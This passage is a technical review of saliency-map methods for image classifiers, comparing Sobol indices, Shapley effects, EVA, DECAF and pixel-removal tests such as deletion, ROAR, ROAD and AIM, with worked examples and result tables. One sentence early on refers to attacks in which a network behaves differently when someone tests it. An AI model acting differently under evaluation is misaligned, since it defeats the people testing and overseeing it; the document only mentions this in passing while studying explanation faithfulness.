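A very low first-order index combined with a high total index now indicates that either region is enough on its own. But the score changes only when a mask hides both regions, which happens once in 400 masks, so a program would need far more masks to estimate these indices. A map that shows only total indices would still have two equally bright regions in both cases.

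### Half-masked photographs

With uniform masks, almost every image the network receives is about half faded. The average of 121 independent mask values has a standard deviation of 0.026, so about 99% of the masks keep between 43% and 57% of the image. The unsigned Sobol method never runs the network on the original image. Its heatmap shows how the score varies among half-faded copies, and the reader has to assume that this also explains the score of the original.

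These masked copies are out-of-distribution, because training photographs don't consist of 121 squares with different contrasts. Fel and colleagues enlarge each mask without smoothing, so neighbouring squares meet at sharp borders, which adds edges that aren't in the scene. A classifier still returns class scores for such an image, but nothing in ordinary training makes those scores sensible. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier of handwritten digits assigned a class to random noise with 91% confidence. A region gets a high index if its visibility affects how strangely the network behaves, even if the region contains no evidence for the class. The difference between real and masked images also makes possible the attacks described earlier, in which a network behaves differently when someone tests it.

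Qiu and colleagues propose a correction for RISE, occlusion and LIME. They train an additional network to estimate how closely each masked image resembles the training data, from 0 for a fully grey image to 1 for the original photograph. They then multiply the class probability by this "inlier score", so that unusual images count for less. For RISE on ImageNet, the correction barely changed the result of the usual pixel-removal test, from 0.116 to 0.113 for ResNet50, where lower is better. On Pascal VOC, the result worsened from 0.187 to 0.212. The corrected maps did better on a revised test, but that test favours them because it multiplies the probabilities by the same inlier score.

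Applying this correction directly to the Sobol method would be risky. Suppose the class probability stays at 0.8 for every mask while the inlier score varies. Their product also varies, so the heatmap would show which regions make a picture look normal, although none of them affects the class probability. Giving odd images less weight in the average would avoid this error, but the mask values would no longer be independent.

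### Independent masks and dependent contents

The variance decomposition requires independent inputs. The mask values meet this condition, but the contents of the regions they cover are still related. A dog's head and body nearly always appear together in photographs, but independent masks often show one and hide the other. Mase and colleagues criticise the same practice in tabular data, where mixing values from different people can produce a record of someone who finished school before being born. They argue that users cannot trust an explanation based on a model's predictions for such cases.

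An alternative is to vary the inputs as they vary in real data, but Sobol indices then lose their usual meaning. Take the score $X_1 + X_2$, where both inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and have correlation $\rho$. The definitions give

$$S_i = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}, \qquad T_i = \frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

| Correlation | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
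| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the two inputs' first-order indices add up to 1.8, and each is larger than the same input's total index, which is supposed to cover the input's effect alone plus its interactions. Knowing one input reveals most of the other, so each first-order index also includes most of the other input's effect. The total indices are small because once one input is fixed, the other can hardly vary, so both seem to matter little.

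*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) states that, in general, Sobol indices no longer separate individual effects from interactions when inputs are dependent. Researchers have tried to extend the variance decomposition to dependent inputs, but Ruess (2024) points out in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* that an importance score can then be negative, which would rank an input the model doesn't use above one it does. According to Mase and colleagues, some of these extensions also don't apply to inputs as ordinary as correlated normal variables.

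The last column of the table shows a different solution, which comes from game theory. Owen (2014), in *Sobol' indices and Shapley value*, treats the inputs as members of a team whose joint product is the variance they explain. To find the Shapley value of an input, imagine adding the inputs to the team one at a time and recording how much the explained variance rises when that input joins. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. For two inputs,

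$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ v(\{1\}) + v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) \big]$$

where $v$ is the share of variance that a group explains.

When the inputs are independent, this splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In the min and max examples, each region therefore gets 0.4 plus half of 0.2, or 0.5, and the shares add up to 1. Owen proved that, for independent inputs, the value always lies between the first-order and total indices. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016) applied the measure to dependent inputs and named it the "Shapley effect". It also found cases with dependent or interacting inputs where first-order and total indices, even together, failed to measure importance properly.

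Owen and Prieur (2017) argue for this approach in *On Shapley Value for Measuring Importance of Dependent Inputs*. Mase and colleagues recount one of Owen and Prieur's examples, in which two on-off inputs can never both be on. If the second is on, changing the first alone would create an impossible case, so that change should not count towards the first input's importance.

Shapley effects are hard to use for heatmaps. An exact calculation covers every group of inputs, and 121 squares form about $2.7 \times 10^{36}$ groups. Sampling makes the calculation manageable, and *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* provides an algorithm for it. But when the squares' contents depend on each other, the calculation also requires a way to determine what could plausibly appear in the hidden part of a photograph, given the visible part. Shapley effects also can't distinguish the min network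 from the max network, since they are 0.5 for both. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, note that these effects measure only individual inputs, and propose an extended index for interactions.

Dependence between inputs can also give credit to an input that the model doesn't use, which is a more serious problem for faithfulness. If the score is simply $X_1$ and the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley effect of $X_2$ is 0.32. On a photograph of a cow, grass could get credit because cows often stand on it, even if it had no effect on the network's output. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage when auditing for fairness, because a model can disadvantage a group through variables associated with it. But it is a fault in a heatmap that should show what the network's output depends on. Independent masks avoid this error, but they test the network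 on unnatural images.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) separates what an input adds itself from what it inherits from other inputs. The paper compares this to a relay race, where a runner may pass on a delay without causing any of it. The method explains a model's behaviour over a whole population. It assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, and the squares of a photograph have no such graph.

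### One photograph or all its masked copies?

Mase and colleagues also write that Sobol indices are "not suited to local importance", meaning the importance of a variable for one particular prediction. Fel and colleagues avoid part of this objection by fixing the photograph and varying only its masks, so different photographs get different maps. But the objection still applies within the set of masks, because the intact photograph, with every mask value equal to 1, is one point in that set and has no special role in the index.

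Exchanging the photograph $x$ and the baseline $b$ shows the consequence. If $g(m)$ is the score of the original masked image, the score after the exchange is

$$f\big(m \cdot b + (1 - m) \cdot x\big) = g(1 - m)$$

With uniform masks, swapping the image and the baseline leaves all the Sobol indices unchanged. If a photograph of a dog is explained using a photograph of a cat as the baseline, the heatmap for the score "dog" is the same as when the cat is explained using the dog as the baseline. With a grey baseline, the map that explains why a photograph scored highly for "dog" would equally explain why a grey image scored low. Integrated Gradients also gives both pictures attributions of the same size, but with opposite signs.

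A Sobol heatmap is therefore better at showing which regions affect the score somewhere between the baseline and the photograph than at explaining the photograph's own score. For single predictions, Mase and colleagues recommend cohort Shapley, which compares the target case with real cases that share some of its features, so it never uses invented data. They demonstrate it on tabular data about criminal defendants. It would be harder to apply to photographs, because few images match a given one in any particular square.

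### Searching every possible change

The Sobol method also tries only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues criticize it and other sampling methods for this, and estimate that testing every combination of 64 image segments would take more than $10^{19}$ runs. Their alternative, EVA, uses verified perturbation analysis, which calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for all input changes up to a given size.

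EVA first finds the upper limit of each rival class's score and the lower limit of the predicted class's score when all pixels may change. The highest rival limit minus the predicted class's limit is the adversarial overlap, $\overline{AO}$. If it is zero or less, no allowed change can lift a rival above the predicted class. EVA then repeats the calculation with region $u$ held fixed:

$$\text{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(\text{all pixels may change}) - \overline{AO}(\text{all except } u \text{ may change})$$

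A region is important if fixing it makes the decision much harder to overturn.

Fel and colleagues measured what the guarantee adds by comparing EVA with a version that tries random changes instead. The table shows deletion and insertion scores on handwritten digits, and the result for the loosest guaranteed limits they tested.

| Version of EVA | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
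|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.101 | 0.621 |
| Guaranteed, loosest limits | 0.148 | 0.588 |
| Guaranteed, tightest limits | 0.089 | 0.736 |

When the limits on the network's output were tight, full coverage gave better maps than sampling in less than a tenth of the time. It did worse than sampling when the limits were loose. Loose limits are still valid, but they include outputs the network can never produce. On CIFAR-10, full coverage did better than sampling on deletion and insertion but worse on two other measures.

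EVA doesn't yet solve the problem for large classifiers. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues used random sampling to estimate the range of values in a late layer and calculated guaranteed limits only from that layer onwards, so the finished map has no guarantee. Each map took about 65 seconds, compared with 12 for RISE. Their comparison doesn't include the Sobol method, so it gives no direct evidence that EVA's maps are better than Sobol maps.

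Incomplete coverage also matters less for a Sobol index than for EVA, which depends on a worst case that a sample can easily miss. A Sobol index is an average, which a moderate sample can estimate well unless the important cases are rare. If a score changed only when ten particular squares were all visible, random on-off masks would show all ten once in 1,024 tries on average. The 32 masks used to estimate the total variance would have about a 3% chance of including such a case. In the other 97% of runs, the estimated variance would be zero and the program could not calculate any indices.

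### Splitting the response into kinds

DECAF, a method from August 2026, addresses the problem that responses of equal size can mean different things. Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, starts with two images that differ in one respect, such as the background, and reveals both gradually from the same blurred image. At each stage $t$, the method records the difference between their scores, $r(t)$. The difference between the finished images, $d$, determines how to classify these responses:

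- If $d$ is large enough to matter, responses with the same sign as $d$ count as evidence.
- Responses with the opposite sign count as contradiction.
- If $d$ is negligible, every response along the way counts as fragility.

The three amounts add up to the total size of the response, so the method loses nothing that a plain magnitude would show.

The tests used ImageNet-9, which provides photographs of the same object on different backgrounds. The main test used 8,289 pairs of cases whose total responses differed by at most 5% but whose observed behaviour differed. One kind of behaviour was a switch to the class associated with the new background. The largest DECAF component matched an observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for magnitude alone.

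This comparison makes the advantage look larger than it is. A single magnitude doesn't indicate which of three categories to choose, so 35.0% is close to guessing. Part of the agreement also follows from the definitions, because the fragility component and the observed behaviour it should match both require a final difference below 0.02. A more demanding test grouped cases of similar magnitude and checked how well each measure ranked them by behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DECAF scored 0.677 and magnitude 0.517, a real but much smaller advantage.

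Another of You's experiments is more relevant to Sobol masks, which show a photograph in patches. Revealing the images patch by patch, instead of all at once, raised the total response by about 80%. Evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. The two ways of revealing an image ranked the networks very differently by total response, with correlations of only 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change, compared with 0.86 and 0.77 for evidence. Some of the variance that the Sobol method measures may therefore be fragility in this sense. You's experiments did not include the Sobol method, so the size of this effect on its heatmaps is unknown.

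DECAF can recover some of the logic that the total index loses for the min and max networks. Here the two images are the photograph with and without the first region. For the min network, removing the region lowers the final score by 1, so the response counts as evidence. For the max network, the final difference is zero. If the first region appears before the second, the score responds strongly and the difference then disappears, so all of the response counts as fragility. If both regions appear evenly, there is no response.

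The label "fragility" therefore needs careful interpretation. In the max network, it marks a region that can substitute for the other, but it could also mark a reaction to an unnatural, half-revealed image. The component does not identify which cause applies.

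## Testing faithfulness by removing pixels

If a heatmap ranks the parts of a photograph correctly, hiding the top-ranked parts should lower the class score quickly. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as the most popular way to compare attribution methods for images. The results depend heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels, the order of removal, and whether a network is trained on the damaged images first.

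### Deletion and insertion

To calculate a deletion score, a program sorts the pixels by importance and replaces them with a baseline in that order. It records the class probability as it goes and averages the results, which gives the area under the curve. A lower score is better. For an insertion score, the program starts from the baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. If $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ is the photograph without its top $k$ pixels, $x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ is the baseline image with only those pixels restored, and $N$ is the number of pixels, then

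$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues point out in *Learn to Rank* (2026) that both scores depend only on how the pixels are ranked. They therefore can't detect errors in the size of the importance values, such as the way Sobol indices exaggerate the difference between strong and weak regions.

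Suppose a photograph has four equal regions: a cat's face, its tail, some grass and the sky. One network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if both the face and the tail are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Another gives 0.9 if either is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. From most to least important, heatmap A ranks the regions face, tail, grass, sky. Heatmap B ranks them face, grass, sky, tail, wrongly putting the tail last. The table shows the probability after each of the four steps and the average.

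| Test and network | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, both needed | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1; average 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1; average 0.1 |
| Insertion, both needed | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9; average 0.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9; average 0.3 |
| Deletion, either enough | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1; average 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1; average 0.7 |
| Insertion, either enough | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9; average 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9; average 0.9 |

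Deletion misses the mistake in heatmap B when the network needs both regions, because hiding the face alone lowers the probability to 0.1. Insertion misses it when either region is enough, because showing the face alone raises the probability to 0.9. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls regions necessary if removing them lowers the score, and sufficient if they can produce the score by themselves.

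### Two verdicts on Sobol heatmaps

Fel and colleagues calculated both scores for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using grey as the baseline. The table shows their results for ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet50.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.264 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.546 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.445 |
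| Gradient times input | 0.140 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.524 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.142 | 0.377 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.145 | 0.258 |
| DeconvNet | 0.159 | 0.307 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.174 | 0.363 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.233 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.154 |

The Sobol method ranks first on deletion but fifth on insertion, where it scores only slightly better than plain saliency. Integrated Gradients drops from second to eighth. The rank correlation between the two orderings of the 11 methods is 0.42, and only 0.22 without occlusion, which ranks last in both.

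Results on the other three networks were similar. Sobol had the best deletion score of the black-box methods on all of them, although Integrated Gradients did better. RISE had the best insertion score on every network. On EfficientNet, Grad-CAM's deletion score of 0.130 was slightly worse than the 0.124 for removing pixels at random, yet its insertion score was the second best of all the methods.

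The Sobol method's lead on deletion is also very small. With half the usual number of forward passes, its score on ResNet50V2 was 0.123, the same as Integrated Gradients. The gap between Sobol and RISE on insertion is much larger.

The texture of the maps may explain the disagreement. Occlusion maps consist of large squares, so deletion removes compact blocks and leaves the rest of the picture intact for longer. Deleting pixels in random order scatters grey specks over the whole picture, and this did more damage than removing the squares that occlusion ranked highest. If specks disrupt a network's output wherever they fall, a speckled map can get a good deletion score without marking the evidence the network used. The same map would do badly on insertion, because a few scattered pixels on a grey background show nothing recognisable, while a smooth map restores a recognisable piece of the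 object early.

Guided backpropagation beat plain saliency on both scores, although it failed the randomization tests. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a map depends properly on what the network has learned.

### Is deletion the better test?

Fel and colleagues prefer deletion because the first few pixels largely determine an insertion score, so a method has to describe how the network responds to nearly all-grey images to score well. But they acknowledge in an appendix that the first steps largely determine deletion scores too. The remaining difference is that deletion starts from the real photograph.

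This is a reasonable argument, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) partly supports it. Insertion starts with an out-of-distribution image, so it favours maps that bring the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps. However, the paper found that deletion scores depend much more on the choice of baseline than insertion scores do. Choosing a better baseline is also hard, because the baselines that remove information most effectively push images out of distribution sooner.

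The preference for images near the original is also hard to reconcile with the Sobol method, whose masks hide about half of the picture. An image can lower a class probability merely by looking strange, but is less likely to raise the probability of one particular class out of 1,000 that way, so a good insertion score seems harder to get by accident.

Neither test is clearly better, so both are worth reporting. Muzellec and colleagues combined them in their study of noisy gradients by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. On ResNet50V2, this difference is 0.419 for RISE, 0.383 for Grad-CAM, 0.315 for SmoothGrad and 0.249 for Sobol, which ranks fourth.

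### When the test resembles the method

Using deletion to judge a Sobol heatmap is also somewhat circular. Deletion replaces pixels with a baseline and measures how far the score falls, but the heatmap was itself made by fading regions towards a baseline and measuring how the score varies. If a network reacts oddly to grey patches in one part of a picture, that part can get a high Sobol index, and removing it during the test triggers the same reaction and makes the index look correct. The method and the test also both miss regions that already resemble the baseline.

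This resemblance may give some methods an advantage. RISE assigns high importance to regions whose visibility keeps the class score high, which is close to what insertion measures. The paper that introduced RISE also introduced the deletion and insertion tests. But the resemblance doesn't guarantee a good score, since occlusion relies on the same kind of removal and came last.

Some newer methods resemble the tests even more closely. Gu and colleagues describe a family of methods that build a ranking one region at a time, each time choosing the region that most improves

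$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Here $G$ is the network's response, $U$ is the set of all regions and $X$ is the set chosen so far. The first term is the response to the chosen regions alone, as in insertion. The other two give the drop in response when those regions are missing, as in deletion. A full search over 50 regions evaluates 1,275 candidates, and PhaseWin produces nearly the same ranking faster.

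Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce heatmaps with low deletion and high insertion scores. On a vision transformer, the second network's heatmaps scored 0.138 on deletion and 0.611 on insertion, compared with 0.186 and 0.554 for Integrated Gradients. Three more steps of optimisation on each test image improved the scores to 0.121 and 0.649.

They warn that optimising individual pixels could exploit weaknesses of the classifier, so they train on larger regions and penalise isolated peaks. They also call the two scores proxies for the quality of an explanation. Because their method is trained to do well on these scores, tests that played no part in the training would be better evidence for their heatmaps. They report that several other tests also favour their method.

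### Retraining the network

As with occlusion, a class score can fall because evidence is missing or merely because the image looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the most important, with the average colour.
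3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a heatmap ranks as most important should cause a larger drop in accuracy if the heatmap is better. The experiments used ResNet50 on three collections of photographs, with between 10% and 90% of the pixels removed and five networks trained for each setting.

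Removing 90% of the pixels at random lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% with retraining. More than four fifths of the loss without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than missing information. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

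| Which pixels go first | ImageNet (%) | Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Plain gradients | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| Random order | 63.5 | 38.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 |

Guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients all did worse than ranking pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap, where accuracy was still 65.0% after removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, did far better, as did VarGrad.

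Plain gradients did poorly when Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed values, which counted those with steep negative slopes as the least important. When they squared the values first, all three basic methods slightly beat the random order. Gradient saliency maps usually use absolute values, which give the same order as squared values, so they do slightly better than chance on this test.

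Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, in which they trained a new network on only the top-ranked pixels. With 10% of the pixels kept on ImageNet, accuracy was 63.3% for SmoothGrad-Squared, 67.6% for plain gradients and 63.6% for a random selection. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore did no better than chance, although it had done very well in the removal test. Hooker and colleagues consider the reverse test less informative because most methods get similar results.

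The clustering of removed pixels may explain part of this contrast. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so when the removed pixels are scattered, a network can still learn a lot from the ones around them. ROAR may therefore give compact maps better scores even if scattered ones describe the original network equally well.

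### What retraining changes

The retrained network differs from the one that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. If it doesn't, those pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may carry the same information.

An example with three features shows how this can mislead. The task is to predict whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ is noise that affects every feature:

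$$x_1 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $x_1 - x_3 = 2z$ is always right. The feature $x_3$ contains no information about $z$, but the model needs it to cancel the noise $\eta$. Setting $x_3$ to zero leaves $2z + \eta$, which has the wrong sign about 15% of the time if $z$ and $\eta$ follow standard normal distributions. A new model trained without $x_3$ can compute $x_1 - x_2 = z$ and is always right again. Under ROAR, $x_3$ would therefore appear unimportant, although the original model depended on it.

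The same issue affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. Only four of their 16 features were informative, and all 16 shared a source of noise. The original model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, but a retrained model's accuracy did not. They took this as proof that the test without retraining was wrong. But a least-squares model fitted to such data also uses the uninformative features to cancel noise, so at least part of the drop came from removing features the model relied on.

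ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the data, rather than what one trained network depends on. It also can't test a single heatmap, and it takes a lot of computation. Computing Sobol heatmaps for all 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take about 95 days at the speed Fel and colleagues report, before any retraining.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining can also give a perfect heatmap a bad result. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and the heatmap marks exactly the object. Replacing the object with grey leaves a grey patch in the same place, so a retrained network can get the answer from the patch, and its accuracy doesn't fall.

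Rong and colleagues analyse this leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask and $x'$ is the image after the program has filled in the missing pixels, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add if the filled-in image were already known.

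If left and right are equally common in the example, a visible grey patch gives values of 0, 1 and 0 bits. The total is 1 bit, which is enough to answer correctly every time. If the filling hides the patch completely, the values are 0, 1 and 1 bits, and no information leaks.

Rong and colleagues therefore propose a test called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise to make the mask harder to see. With this change, the ranking of methods depended less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. They could also skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which saved up to 99% of the computation. Without retraining, the test examines the original network, so the objection about a changed model no longer applies.

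### Replacing pixels with adversarial values

Filling holes from neighbouring pixels can leave some of the evidence in place. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) therefore proposes Adversarial Information Masking. The method first alters the whole image in the direction that most increases the network's error, until accuracy is close to chance. It then copies values from this altered version into the original, one group of pixels at a time. Accuracy should fall faster when the most important pixels are replaced first than when the least important are replaced first.

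They compared this with a version of ROAD and with setting pixels to zero, using three networks and three image collections. The table shows the average loss of accuracy when the most important pixels are replaced first, where 1 equals the loss from replacing every pixel.

| Method | Adversarial values | Filling from neighbours | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.824 |
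| Integrated Gradients | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.843 |
| Plain gradients | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.826 |
| Random order | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, removing them in Grad-CAM's order did no more damage than removing them in a random order, and Integrated Gradients' order did the most. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM's order did the most damage of the methods shown. This fits the explanation that scattered blank pixels harm a network wherever they fall, and suggests that Integrated Gradients' good deletion scores partly reflect the texture of its maps.

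Replacing pixels with zeros also gave contradictory results for the two removal orders. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the orders was −0.62, so methods that ranked high in one order tended to rank low in the other. The correlation was 0.49 with adversarial values and 0.76 with filling from neighbours. Filling gave the most consistent rankings for all three networks on ImageNet, while adversarial values gave the most consistent rankings in five of the nine combinations of network and image collection. Hsieh and colleagues note that consistency alone doesn't show that a test is unbiased, since leftover evidence can also make the rankings agree.

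They also checked whether each test gives a false difference between the two orders when the ranking is random. On images, the difference was 0.000 with adversarial values, −0.001 with zeros and 0.022 with filling. Their test was therefore no better than zeros on images, although it did better on some other kinds of data.

Adversarial replacement measures how easily an attack on the chosen pixels misleads the network. Using it to test faithfulness assumes that this matches the effect of removing the evidence, but the two may differ because a person may still see the same object in the altered pixels. For very small changes in the worst direction, the fall in the score depends only on the absolute gradients of the replaced pixels, as in adversarial training. Ranking pixels by absolute gradient would then be the best possible strategy by construction. Plain gradients did not come first on images,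 so the changes were probably too large for this approximation to hold.

The choice of replacement also affected which method scored best. The study covered images, two representations of sound and three of brain recordings. In all six cases, a different method scored best with adversarial values than with the other two replacements. For images, however, the winner was a variant of Grad-CAM whose lead over Grad-CAM was negligible.

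### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

*Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) concludes that existing tests don't allow a fair or meaningful comparison of saliency maps, because each test makes implicit assumptions. The September 2026 study of breast scans by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much one of these assumptions, the choice of what replaces the removed pixels, can matter.

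The researchers tested seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. A vision transformer divides an image into patches that exchange information through attention, so the researchers could block the chosen patches from this exchange without needing a replacement value. They compared this "attention masking" with replacing the patches with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan.

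The table gives deletion scores for the five methods that can explain a particular class. Lower scores are again better. Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR combine a transformer's attention values with gradients.

| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
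| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of a random order. The black value was far outside the range of the scans. The scores were also close to 0.33, which is roughly the probability each class gets when a model can't tell three classes apart. This suggests that a few black patches were enough to destroy the prediction, wherever they were.

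Attention masking clearly separated the methods from a random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice, but it works only for transformers. Replacing pixels with the darkest value in each scan also separated the methods well, so fixed replacement values can work. They work much better when they fall within the normal range of the data.

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods under every replacement, but their order changed. They tied on deletion with attention masking. Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better when only the first 30% of the deletion steps counted.

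Part of their advantage came from explaining a particular class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. The two remaining methods use only attention and can't distinguish between classes, so Poolpol and colleagues compared them only with maps averaged in this way.

The study covers a single task and a model that classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Explanations of a weak model can still be faithful, but the methods may rank differently on a stronger one. GMAR's results are also uncertain because the paper gives its deletion score with attention masking as 0.412 in one place and about 0.445 in another.

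HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM under all four replacements. But in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where part of the image could not affect the network, HiResCAM was the only method that never highlighted that part. The results may conflict because the networks and tasks were different. Removal tests may also favour Grad-CAM's more diffuse maps, even when those maps include areas the network doesn't use.

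## What a person can conclude from a heatmap

Removal tests check how well a heatmap ranks the regions of an image by importance. People usually want to conclude more than that, such as whether a network would still find a tumour without the hospital's label in the image, or whether another network recognises huskies or only snow. Some of these conclusions don't follow even from correctly computed importance scores.

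### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A person might want to use a feature's attribution alone to predict how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. For example, they might ask whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods, which share two properties, cannot reliably answer such questions.

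Completeness means that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

With a single baseline image, this is the completeness property of Integrated Gradients described earlier. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

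Four models, each with a single input, show the problem. The input is 1, the baseline is 0, and each model's score changes linearly between the values in the table. With only one input, completeness alone means the attribution must equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
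| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but a small increase in the input raises A's score and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took SHAP values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. This doesn't follow in general, because model C has an attribution of zero although its score responds to the input.

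The proof extends the construction to many features. If the other features have no effect, linearity reduces the problem to a model with one input, and completeness fixes the attribution as the score minus its average over the baseline. One can then choose any behaviour near the input and bend the function elsewhere until the attribution has any desired value. ReLU networks can represent such bends because they are piecewise linear. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range of small changes, as a black baseline does for every pixel that isn't nearly black.

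Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls. If it answers "falls" with probability $q$ for model A, it must do the same for model B. Its chance of being right is $1-q$ for A and $q$ for B, which add up to 1, exactly as for a coin toss. The general theorem is

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Here, specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance among all models with the other behaviour.

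The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, starting with simple curves such as $ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At an input of 1, the slope is $2a - 1$. If the baseline distribution has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the attribution is $0.4a - 1$. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

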